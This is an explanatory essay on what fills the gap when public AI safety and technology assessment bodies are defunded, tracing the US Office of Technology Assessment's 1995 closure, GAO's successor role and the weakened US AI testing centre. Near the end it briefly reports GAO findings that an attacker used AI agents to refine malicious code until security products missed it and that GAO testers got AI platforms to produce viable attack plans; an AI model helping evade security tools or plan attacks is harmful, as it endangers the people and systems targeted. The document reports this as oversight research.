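# What fills the gap when a public AI safety body is defunded or reorganised

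## What public assessment bodies do, and how they are lost

As of December 2026, the small Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models for the US government has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Meanwhile, the companies that build the models are hiring their own auditors. Six have promised the White House that they will do so by 31 December, but Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

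The US centre is a recent example of a public assessment body, a publicly funded organisation that studies or tests technology and advises government or the public, usually without any power to regulate. Governments have been opening and closing such bodies since the 1970s. When one closes, it is usually hard to say what replaced it because a single body does several jobs. A university may take over one job and a company another, while the rest lapse. Counting by function is clearer, where a function is one job, such as testing or publishing. Any organisation that takes over a function is a successor, whether or not anyone asked it to. A vacuum is a function that nobody now performs to a comparable standard.

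### Assessment, regulation, audit and research

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform public decisions. The term has never had one agreed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history of the office that did this work for the US Congress until 1995, gathers definitions from the 1960s onwards. The fullest came in 1967 from Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign for such an office. In his account, an assessor sorts a technology's consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain, then traces them from direct effects to indirect ones, and gives the policymaker a list of possible actions with the likely results of each. He called this "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment".

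In 1970 an academic critic told Daddario's subcommittee that societies are too interconnected for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that markets should steer technology instead. Others joked that TA stood for "technology arrestment". Daddario's definition already conceded part of the critic's point, since it emphasised short-term effects that an assessor could predict with useful confidence and mostly left aside changes in values. The objection is also much weaker against testing than against forecasting. A competent person can find out whether an AI model can break into a particular computer system by letting it try. The AI institutes have mostly chosen to do this kind of testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations, meaning tests of what a system can do and how it behaves,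 as central to the Japanese, UK and US institutes.

An assessor reports on a product, while a regulator can forbid it or order its maker to change it. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and that it takes no responsibility for any decision to release a model. One agency can do both jobs. The US car-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

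Assessment is harder to distinguish from audit. An external auditor checks whether the controls a company claims to have exist and work. If the company has never claimed to control a particular danger, the auditor may have nothing to check. An assessor asks what the technology might do, including things about which nobody has made any promise. The White House pact of September 2026 falls under audit. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) described it as a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and internal controls. Senator Daniel Inouye drew the same distinction in 1995, when he argued that Congress could not hand technology assessment to its General Accounting Office because that office employed auditors and accountants, "not scientists".

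Academic research differs from public assessment mainly in who picks the question and when the answer arrives. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in 2006 that universities produce valuable work on technology, but rarely when Congress needs it or in a form that overworked generalists can use. The two kinds of work overlap. The UK institute also does basic research, though its founders meant it to concentrate on questions that universities and companies leave alone.

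### Six functions

Public assessment bodies do up to six jobs. They test systems the public cannot access, advise decision-makers, publish findings, develop methods and standards, work with foreign counterparts, and keep experts in government who can judge others' claims.

Testing is the hardest job for an outsider to copy, because an outsider can test an AI model before its release only if the developer grants access for a pre-deployment evaluation. The UK government gave two reasons in 2023 for doing such tests itself. The first was that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. The second was that tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

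An assessment body can advise decision-makers privately and without recommending a choice. The US Office of Technology Assessment, for example, set out options for Congress and left the decision to members. Publishing is a separate job with its own rules. The 1972 act that created the Office required it to give each assessment to the committee that had requested it, and allowed but did not require public release. A body can therefore advise well and publish nothing, which leaves outsiders unable to check its work or use it to challenge a company's claims.

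Someone also has to decide what counts as a good test. The UK institute (UK AISI) spent much of its first year building evaluation suites, sets of tests that its staff can rerun on each stronger model. The next step is standards, under which many organisations agree to test in the same way. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes suit this work partly because they can bring companies and researchers together while representing the public interest. Cooperation with foreign counterparts overlaps with standards work but also includes exchanging results. A private evaluator can talk to foreign governments but can hardly exchange secret findings with them. In a statement attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, promised that the American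 institute would work "in lockstep" with the UK's.

The last function, keeping people in government who can judge what others claim, was the original reason for having such a body in the United States. In a 1963 hearing, George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained of having to "take a great deal on faith" when the executive branch brought proposals to Congress. Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees relied for advice on "the very scientists who will spend the money". The same worry applies to relying on AI developers for advice. The loss of this function is also the hardest to see, because an official who can no longer tell a sound safety claim from a weak one may go on signing papers for years.

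Few bodies do all six. The 1972 act barred the Office of Technology Assessment from running laboratories or test facilities, so the United States lost no testing capacity when the office closed. Closing an AI institute would remove a great deal of testing capacity, and any comparison between the two has to account for that difference.

### Six ways to lose a body

Abolition is the most straightforward way to lose an assessment body. A legislature or minister ends its legal existence, and only a new law or decision can restore it. Defunding leaves the body's legal basis in place. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed its statute, so in principle an appropriation could reopen it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies do their work, also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009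 with $1.5 million. The House of Representatives approved $6 million for the Office of Technology Assessment in 2019, but the final spending act included no money for it.

The other four ways leave the body formally open. A government can remove its leaders, or let them leave without replacing them. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), Bennet reported that the head of the US centre's parent institute had also become the centre's acting director. Someone with two jobs has less time for each, and probably less standing to resist pressure.

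A government can also stop a body from publishing. It may issue a formal ban, or officials may never approve the next report, and outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. In August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the US centre's reports had stopped.

A transfer moves the work, or the people who do it, elsewhere. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials out of the US centre. A transfer can preserve a function or end it, depending largely on whether the staff, the money and the access to companies all move together, and whether the new host lets the staff publish.

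The remaining case is a new name with a changed remit, which attracts the most attention and is the least informative. A body can drop "safety" from its name without stopping its testing. The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. When it became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept its research team, chair and safety testing, while two other tasks, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the parent department. The institute now had a narrower remit and a longer funding commitment. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies records a wider remit since then, with more on cyber threats, but still lists testing before and after release, published reports and work on international standards. The catalogue doesn't show how staff divide their time, so a less visible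 shift of effort remains possible.

Labels can change without any reorganisation. The US administration has called all AI "super intelligence" since September 2026, whatever its ability. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page of the US standards institute that houses the centre, now has that heading, though it describes ordinary work on research, testing, guidelines and standards. Conversely, the Office of Technology Assessment has had no employees for three decades, but its name remains in federal law. Budgets, staff lists, access agreements and the date of the last published report are much better evidence of a body's condition than its name.

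### Six tests for a successor

An organisation can take over a function but perform it worse than the body it replaces. Six tests help to judge whether it meets a comparable standard.

| Test | Question | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can it examine the system itself, early enough to matter? | It sees only what the developer chooses to show |
| Independence | Can it reach an unwelcome finding without paying for it? | The organisation under examination can end its income |
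| Competence | Does it have people who can do the work? | It checks documents because it cannot run the tests |
| Openness | Can outsiders read the findings and the methods? | Only the client gets the report |
| Permanence | Will it still do this in five years? | One grant or one contract pays for everything |
| Power to make findings count | Does anyone have to act, or at least reply? | The developer can ignore the result at no cost |

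Public bodies do not pass all of these either. The UK institute's access initially rested on company pledges, its funding for the rest of the decade depended on showing a continued need, and it had no say over releases. The Office of Technology Assessment was stronger on access, because executive departments had a legal duty to supply it with information and its board could issue subpoenas. But critics questioned its independence. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised its quality controls but accused some of its staff of political bias over missile defence. A fair comparison therefore sets a successor beside the body it replaced, with its faults, rather than an ideal one.

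Passing one test can make it harder to pass another. A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access has a reason to be gentle with that developer. An institute close to a head of government may get more money and attention, but also run a greater risk that someone edits its findings. There is no formula for trading one test off against another, so it is sensible to state, for each function, which tests a successor passes and which it fails.

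### An invented example

Suppose a country has a Model Testing Office with 60 staff and a budget of 12 million a year. Developers send it their models a month before release and switch off the safeguards on request. In March a minister orders the Office to publish nothing more. The minister can truthfully tell parliament that the Office has kept all its staff and its full budget. In May the staff find that a new model's safeguards fail in one attempt out of five, but the order prevents them from publishing the result.

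Testing has survived intact, since the staff found the fault. Advice now reaches fewer people, because the minister reads a memo that the hospitals and banks about to buy the model do not see. Publishing has stopped. Work on methods has partly survived, because the staff can still invent a better test, but no outside researcher can check it and no standards body can adopt it. Foreign counterparts may still receive the result if the order covers only public release, not confidential exchange. All the experts are still on staff in May. Some will probably leave over the next year or two, since researchers build careers on published work, but this is a guess, and others might stay for the access.

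Now suppose two successors publish assessments. The developer releases its own test results, and it has access and competence but not independence. A non-profit group buys the model on release day and publishes everything it finds. It is independent and open, but it fails on access because it starts a month late and sees the model only with its safeguards on. Together the two publish more pages than the Office ever did, but nobody independent tells the public what a model can do before it goes on sale. A foreign institute with the same early access could fill that gap for as long as its own government let it publish.

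## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972, nine years after Miller and Bartlett complained that members lacked technical advice of their own. For the next 23 years the Office worked only for Congress.

### How a request became a report

The Act put the Office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the parties. The Office's director also sat on the board but had no vote. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress, and the board could dismiss the director before the end of a six-year term. According to an older Congressional Research Service paper, a 1967 bill proposed a board made up entirely of public representatives. Later drafts reduced their share, and the final Act left them off the board. Ten outsiders sat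 on a separate advisory council instead, and Daddario later complained that its role was "ill-defined".

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, as could the board, or the director after consulting the board. Committees asked for far more studies than the Office could take on, so the board chose among the requests. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican who sat on the board for 18 years, told the Senate that no study went ahead without the board's approval. In the same debate (Congressional Record, 1995), Senator Patty Murray said that both parties had backed the request for 79% of the reports since 1980.

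Once the board agreed, a team of staff from several disciplines took on the question. They recruited an advisory panel from universities, companies and interest groups, held workshops and commissioned papers from contractors. The panel gave advice, but the staff wrote the conclusions. They sent the draft to outside reviewers and then to the board, which certified that it was unbiased. A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages (Graves and Schuman, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, 2020).

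The Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* is with Peter Blair, a former assistant director who ran the Office's energy programme. He defends the Office, so his account is more reliable on how it worked than on how good it was. He recalls that contractors wrote the earliest reports, in language too technical for congressional staff to use, and that the Office's own staff then took over the writing. They also condensed findings into one-page "Senator-sized summaries". The Office never used its board's subpoena power. When an agency was slow to hand over information, board members who also chaired committees could press the agency themselves.

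The Office's first assessment recommended a policy. Blair thinks this was a mistake, and the staff never did it again. Instead, they set out several options and the likely consequences of each. The National Academies, the non-profit scientific bodies that also advise Congress, generally bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. Peha argued in 2006 that many members would rather see the pros and cons and make up their own minds. Even without a recommendation, though, a report is not neutral. Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, objected that someone still has to decide which effects and options to study, and that an objective tone can hide those judgements.

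### From request to effect

Blair's best example is a study of electricity from the 1980s. Nuclear plants were running far over budget, the country had too few transmission lines, and some people wanted to let power companies compete. Committees informally urged the Office to look ahead, and the formal question became whether the system would fail if Congress deregulated it. The staff concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. A more competitive industry would need more power lines, so they followed up with narrower work on the effects of electromagnetic fields. Utilities were telling John Dingell, a senior House member who dealt with energy, that the industry would collapse, and Blair remembers him as particularly grateful. The industry did later open up to competition, but a few utilities were already pushing for that change, and Blair was assessing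 his own programme.

Stevens, who received the Office's work as a senator, gave a similar account. He said that the Office's January 1990 summary of *Critical Connections*, its study of communications, started him thinking about how the government allocated radio frequencies. The government was then giving them away by lottery, and a $20 application could win spectrum worth up to $1 billion. He pressed for a change in three successive Congresses, Congress acted in 1993, and auctions had raised about $12 billion by July 1995. Economists had proposed selling spectrum decades earlier, so the Office can claim credit for drawing a senator's attention to the problem, but not for the idea of selling spectrum.

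Other claims of influence vary in strength. Senator Edward Kennedy, who worked with the Republican Orrin Hatch on the 1988 law restricting employers' use of lie detectors, said a Senate committee relied heavily on the Office's review of polygraph research when drafting it. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, credited the Office with saving $60 billion because it had testified that a planned $80 billion for synthetic fuels was too much, and Congress then spent only $20 billion. His figure assumes that the Office's testimony alone caused the reduction. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* claims only that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

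### Size and output

Sources disagree about the Office's size mainly because they count different people. From 1985 the law capped permanent staff at 143, the figure Murray gave the Senate. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who led the Senate case for closure, gave a total of 203, which probably includes temporary staff and contractors. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, though adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992.

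The fullest account of the Office's output is a farewell speech by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of the glassmaker Corning. *In Memoriam* (Houghton 1995) lists nearly 750 publications, made up of full assessments, shorter background papers and technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. At its height the Office had 30 to 60 projects under way and published up to 55 reports a year. In some years it drew on as many as 1,500 outside advisers. Murray put the number at over 5,000, perhaps by counting everyone the staff consulted. By 1995, several European governments, including the British and the Danish, had copied or adapted the model.

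### How Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that promised to cut committee staff by a third. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to eliminate a whole agency so that his party would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. The Office took less than 1% of Congress's own budget. At a hearing in April 1995 a witness from the Heritage Foundation told House members that they should abolish the Office even though it did "good work and useful work".

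The House committee's budget bill for 1996 contained no money for the Office. On 21 June Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring some. Houghton moved to amend the proposal to give the Office $15 million and make it part of the Congressional Research Service, the branch of the Library of Congress that writes briefings for members. The House accepted Houghton's change by 228 to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The next day party leaders agreed to scrap the result, and the House passed the proposal by 220 to 204, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) recounts. According to the Congressional Research Service history, the transfer amendment did not pass, but the roll call in the Congressional Record shows that it did.

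The House had taken the $15 million from the Library, and the Librarian of Congress strongly opposed the plan. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to avoid that dispute by taking the money from other accounts through small percentage cuts, including to the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. The Senate killed his amendment 54 to 45 on 20 July, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the Office. Their bill included $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, though the Congressional Research Service records that the Office received only $3.6 million.

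The Office closed on 29 September 1995, at the end of the fiscal year and before the law that ended its funding took effect. President Clinton vetoed the bill for a reason unrelated to the Office, because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. The same text became law on 19 November.

### Slow, duplicative and partisan

Critics were largely right that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were supposed to inform. Blair concedes this but says the National Academies were at least as slow. The defenders' best reply was that earlier work let the staff answer new questions quickly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, the staff briefed members within days because they had published reports on bomb detection and related measures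 in 1991 and 1992. Earlier work helped when a subject came up again, but not when a committee had already voted.

Mack also complained that the Office had written nothing on the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator that was one of the largest scientific projects Congress had considered in years. Hollings answered, in the debate printed in the Congressional Record, that the Office could study only what committees asked for, and that the chairs who favoured the collider did not want a study. In fact the Act also let the board or the director start a study, but many board members were committee chairs themselves. Blair recalls that when the Office's second director drew up his own list of priorities, they decided that it undermined their ability to get the studies they wanted. Dependence on the chairs seems a more serious weakness than slowness, because an assessor that takes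 its questions from powerful chairs may never examine the projects they most want to protect.

The main argument for defunding the Office in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, called it "a luxury" and compared its 50 major reports of the previous year with 11,000 from the Congressional Research Service. The comparison means little, because the Service mostly summarised existing research while the Office convened experts to produce new assessments. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, argued more persuasively that the Library and the General Accounting Office had built up their own technical capacity, so Congress was paying for the same thing several times over. Grassley, who sat on the Office's board, replied that 58% of its staff held doctorates, compared with 4% at the General Accounting Office, and that the auditors relied on the Office for their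 science. Mack's own figures also weakened the case, since they showed the General Accounting Office losing a quarter of its posts, from 5,150 to 3,865, while Congress was asking it to take on extra work.

The accusation of partisanship rested mostly on the Office's work on missile defence. It published a background paper in 1984 and two later assessments that were critical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called this work "pernicious and distorted". Blair responds that the 1984 paper addressed a narrow technical question, whether the system would work, and that the evidence at the time indicated it would not work as first envisaged.

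The conduct of members of Congress is better evidence against a general bias than Blair's word. Grassley, Hatch, Stevens and Houghton defended the Office against their own party's leadership. In a 1995 debate on medical malpractice, Republican senators relied on its finding that caps on damages reduced costs, and Kennedy, whose position the finding weakened, said he had no cause to question the Office's impartiality. This does not show that every paper was fair. Heritage's 1984 complaint was strongest about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, which therefore lacked the Office's main safeguard against bias.

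The charges against the Office probably mattered less than the push to cut the budget. Even the members who closed it praised its work. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill, said that it had "done a good job". Graves and Schuman judge that resentment over missile defence and a perceived left-leaning staff counted for far less than the symbolic value of the cut. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, agrees, and adds that the Office had few friends among ordinary members because it served committees. Many of those who arrived after the 1994 election had never heard of it. As an insider, Blair has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that clears the Office's work, but the Heritage testimony of April 1995, from the opposing side, also supports his account.

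### What became of the Act

Congress left the Act in place, although a note under it in the U.S. Code, headed "Termination of Office of Technology Assessment", could easily suggest otherwise. The note's two provisions refer to the Office's "elimination" and "abolition" but repeal nothing. They cover up to 60 days' pay for dismissed staff and the transfer of the Office's computers, library and records to the official who manages the Capitol buildings. U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) shows that the section creating the Office was still in force in January 2024.

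Reviving the office would still take more than an appropriation. Congressional leaders would have to appoint a board, which has not existed since 1995, and the board would have to find a director. The staff, the advisers and the working relationships with committees did not survive with the statute. The reports were better preserved. Staff kept writing until the end, more than 30 studies were due to reach committees after the office closed, and Houghton announced that the whole collection would come out on CD-ROM in January 1996.

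## Who took over the Office's work, 1995 to 2026

In their 1995 report, the House appropriators who ended the Office's funding assigned any functions worth keeping to the Congressional Research Service or the General Accounting Office, the audit agency since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They wrote that Congress could also draw on the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions. The Senate appropriators objected to giving functions to the Service because they thought it worked so differently from the Office that a merger would "substantially harm" the Service. The final law closed the Office without moving its staff or budget to any of these bodies.

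### The Research Service and the National Academies

Blair (2013), in *After the Fall*, writes that the Congressional Research Service never took up the Office's mission, although the congressional leadership had assumed it would. Congress never directed the Service to assess technology, so it had little reason to try. In its history of the Office, the Service writes that most of its analysis takes hours, days or weeks, and even its most complex reports take only several months. In 1999 it moved most of its science analysts into units for energy, health, defence and other subjects, and left a small group to cover research policy. Blair called the result a "significant dilution" of the Service's science coverage, but the Service's managers thought it could now give Congress fuller answers. Both may be right. An analyst who understands batteries is probably more useful to a member writing an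 energy bill if she sits with the energy team, but a scattered staff is badly placed to spend 18 months on one study.

The National Academies seemed a better candidate, since they could call on experts in almost any field. Congress asked them for more studies after the Office closed, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. Graves (2018), in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*, explains why the fit was poor. The Academies work under contract, so even a study that Congress orders by law has to wait for negotiations. Many of the people who run and write the studies have little experience of Congress. The Office's experts, by contrast, were a shared staff whom members could consult while drafting a bill. Blair, who held a senior post at the Academies by 2019 and had no obvious reason to play down their reports, agrees that they are of a different kind from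 the Office's.

### Think tanks, lobbyists and a private institute

Packard had told the House that contractors could do the work if necessary. Soon after Congress voted to close the Office, Vary Coates discussed a private continuation in The Scientist. Coates observed that the Office had usually influenced Congress indirectly, through constituents and journalists who used its analysis. If so, a private institute that published equally good reports might have kept much of that influence. At least one group tried. Graves records in a footnote that an Institute of Technology Assessment stepped in after 1995 and was defunct by 2018. Such an institute has to find a paying client for every study, and no federal agency is legally required to give it information.

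Lobbyists and think tanks advise Congress without being asked. Graves compares lobbyists to defence lawyers. A maker of self-driving cars knows how its sensors work, but it pays its lobbyists to fend off regulation and scrutiny, so members hear only one side. He says think tanks mostly employ lawyers and political operatives, with few engineers, and very rarely write a paper because a committee asked for it. Graves was writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that wanted the Office back, which makes his criticism of think tanks more credible but his conclusion that no existing body can replace the Office somewhat less credible.

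Some of the expertise that Congress lost went to these same groups. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on how government works, found that stagnant pay was driving congressional staff into lobbying and think-tank jobs. Congress then relied on outsiders it had trained. Fellowships run by scientific societies and charities bring some scientists and engineers into Congress. But fellows usually stay for a year and work for one member or committee, and House ethics rules require the placement to serve mainly the fellow's education.

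### How GAO began to assess technology

For six years after the Office closed, no congressional agency had its job. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on one trial assessment and left the subject open. Three senators asked for a study of technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by features such as fingerprints. It ran the study through its normal audit process and had the National Academies convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice. The report came out in November 2002. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, outside evaluators thought that GAO "did a very good job" but worried about bureaucratic hurdles and about keeping two different cultures in one agency.

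Congress then continued the programme but kept it small. For 2005 GAO asked for $545,000 and four posts, enough to produce one assessment a year. The House rejected an amendment that would have added $30 million for a full centre. The Senate appropriators limited GAO to subjects that the leaders of both chambers supported. In 2007 the appropriators decided against a separate assessment body because of the cost. For 2008 Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for the work, about a ninth of the Office's last budget before adjusting for inflation.

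Congress funded GAO's programme, but as of 2020 it had never written this role into law. Its instructions to GAO appeared only in the reports that accompany spending bills. The Office still had a statute but no money.

The programme grew quickly only after 2018, when Congress asked GAO to create a more prominent office for science and technology. GAO opened its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019 with 49 staff, and two years later the team had more than 100.

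### Counting the output

The Office issued nearly 750 publications in about 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, slightly fewer than one a year. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) compares similar totals, with 18 assessments for GAO, and the contrast seems to reflect very badly on GAO.

The two counts cover different things, however. The Office's total includes everything it issued, down to workshop proceedings, while GAO's includes only its longest and most formal product and leaves out all its audits of technology programmes. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* counts 157 GAO reports on science and technology over 16 years, on subjects from defence to medical devices. GAO itself used a still wider definition, claiming nearly 200 products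 on science and information technology in the 2018 fiscal year alone, according to Behrens (2019) in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*.

| What the count includes | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the Office published | About 23 years to 1995 | Nearly 750 | About 33 |
| GAO technology assessments | 2002 to 2019 | 16 | About 1 |
| GAO science and technology reports | 16 years | 157 | About 10 |
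| GAO science and information technology products | 2018 | Nearly 200 | Nearly 200 |
| The GAO team's assessments, audits and two-page summaries | 2019 to February 2025 | 152 | About 25 |

GAO's yearly output is therefore one, ten or 200 products, depending on the source. The larger counts overstate its assessment work because many of those products are audits. A fairer comparison counts only full assessments. Reid credited the Office with 50 major reports in the year before it closed, while GAO's team issued six technology assessments in 2024. Some of Reid's 50 may have been shorter papers, but differing definitions alone can't explain a gap of about eight to one.

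### The 2019 study and the campaign to revive the Office

Members of Congress have tried to bring the Office back for most of the time since it closed. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, tried for ten years. In 2004 he and Houghton, who had tried to save the Office in 1995, proposed a compromise in which GAO would house a centre with its own congressional board, advisory panels and budget line, but the bill failed. Bill Foster, another physicist, and Mark Takano, a California Democrat, pressed for funding in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The votes split largely along party lines, although several Republican committee chairs supported the funding.

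The campaign to revive the Office had its best chance in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it, but the final spending act left the money out. Congress had meanwhile commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study whether Congress needed a separate body for advice on science and technology. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) describes the study, for which researchers interviewed 127 people. Only 24 were current congressional staff and one, Foster, was a sitting member. Some staff said they were too busy to talk.

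The study sorted advice into six types and found gaps in four: contacts with outside experts, personal consultation, short reports, and scanning for coming issues. It did not list full technology assessments as a gap. The larger problem, according to the study, was that Congress could no longer absorb the advice it was already getting. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The study recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and appointing a science and technology adviser, whose office would help committees hire their own experts.

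Panel members said afterwards that they had not evaluated reviving the Office, because Congress had spent two decades building up GAO instead. One of them, Michael McCord, said that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring it back, and doubted that support would last if it did. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because Congress had asked whether it needed a new body and the panel based much of its answer on Congress's own past refusals. Takano's deputy chief of staff, Yuri Beckelman, made much the same point at the launch, arguing that it was up to members of Congress to work out how to defend the Office, and that a bipartisan board would make it easier to defend than a lone adviser.

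McCord's worry is still reasonable, since a bipartisan board did not protect the Office in 1995. Congress took only the cheapest part of the advice. Its final act for 2020 gave GAO an extra $40 million, partly for science staff, but created no adviser. Takano tried again in May 2025, when 34 House members asked for $6 million to restart the Office, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025). The House committee's bill for 2027 does not list the Office among the agencies it would fund.

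### An assessor inside an audit agency

Much of the case for reviving the Office rests on GAO's culture. Takano and Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, wrote in 2019, "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." An assessor has to make judgements about things that have not happened, and an agency that depends on its reputation for accuracy may not want to. The House appropriators agreed in 2019 that GAO's structure and culture "somewhat constrain" its ability to do what the Office did. The American Action Forum, a think tank, separately argued that GAO's reports gave few policy options and that it lacked the Office's in-house expertise.

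GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an account of its services that Congress requested, describes an assessment of regenerative medicine with 11 policy options and one of natural hazard forecasting with five. GAO's team published its first paper on distant technologies in November 2024 and a second, on neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of orbital debris, in April 2026. It has also produced 53 two-page summaries, most of which took about three months each, so GAO has partly answered the old criticism that the Office was slow.

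Expertise is still a weaker point for GAO. It counted 42 doctorates in a team that it expected to reach 175 people, about a quarter. Grassley's figure for the Office in 1995 was 58%. But the team's share is well above the 4% he gave for the whole of GAO at the time, and the Office's reports also drew heavily on outside advisers, as GAO's do.

Blair objects that GAO has no equivalent of the Office's board to tie its work to what committees are about to debate, and that the volume of its auditing weakens that connection further. One advantage of having no board is that GAO can start technology assessments without waiting for a committee chair to ask, and it often does. But when its technology assessment team chooses its own subjects, fewer members of Congress feel that the work belongs to them. The team also has no budget line or hiring power of its own, so its size depends on decisions about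 the whole agency.

### The team in 2025 and 2026

GAO told Congress in March 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the four gaps from the 2019 study. This is its own assessment, and the evidence is mostly a count of services provided, though the count is impressive. In 2024 the team gave more than 90 technical consultations, and over 2023 and 2024 GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills. Requests about AI had risen sharply. For one committee, they worked continuously for six months on several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. This is probably the closest anyone has come to replacing the Office's day-to-day advice.

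The staff numbers are less secure. The 175 was projected for 2025, and in April of that year GAO expected to lose 126 employees across the whole agency over the year. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, testified that the agency's appropriation had stayed flat since 2024, at about $812 million, while its costs rose. Even with the increase she requested, GAO would have 3,210 full-time posts, 10% fewer than at the end of 2024. The testimony breaks spending down by type, not by team, so it does not show what Congress pays for technology assessment.

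The House has twice tried to go much further. MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul* reported that a subcommittee voted 6 to 4 in June 2025 to cut GAO to $415 million. Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that it would have to stop all technical assistance to members, and according to Duffany the assessment team faced elimination. Congress ultimately kept the budget flat. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reported that the full committee approved $611.9 million for 2027 in May 2026. That would be a cut of $200 million. An attempt to add money for GAO failed 27 to 33, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows that neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of July.

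Democrats accuse Republicans of punishing GAO for investigating whether the White House is illegally withholding money that Congress has approved, a dispute that has little to do with technology. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House committee, said in 2025 that he wanted to curb GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". By Brown's figures, requests and legal mandates take up at least 95% of GAO's resources, but the work GAO starts itself includes some of the technology assessments. Moving a function into a larger agency makes it a less visible target, but also exposes it to political attacks on that agency.

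GAO continued its work on AI throughout this period. Brown's list of 44 finished and continuing assessments since 2019 includes eight with AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the environmental effects of generative AI. The latest, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), describes an attacker who used several AI agents in June 2026 to refine malicious code until security products missed it. GAO took its examples of attacks from industry reporting, so Congress still depends on what companies choose to disclose about them.

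Two other recent GAO reports, both headed *Artificial Intelligence*, show how far its methods extend. The first, from October 2026, examined whether the Defense Department was following its own policy on responsible AI. Among other things, it recommended that the department's AI chief settle who does what in the department's coordinating forum and how often the forum meets. The audit is useful, but it takes the department's policy as its starting point. The second, released in November, describes covert tests in which GAO staff used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. The Office's statute did not let it do such work in-house. But GAO tested products already in common use, so its work does not replace pre-deployment evaluation.

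Will (2026) reports in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes further technology assessments and faster hiring of AI specialists. Will also reports that departures have hit GAO's information technology unit hard. GAO has taken over some of the Office's work on methods too, by writing a handbook on conducting assessments. Blair found that organisations modelled on the Office flourished in Europe while the field stalled in the United States. GAO's foreign contacts are largely with other countries' audit offices, and in 2023 and 2024 its staff trained more than 50 foreign auditors in information technology and emerging technologies.

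### Did Congress decide worse without the Office?

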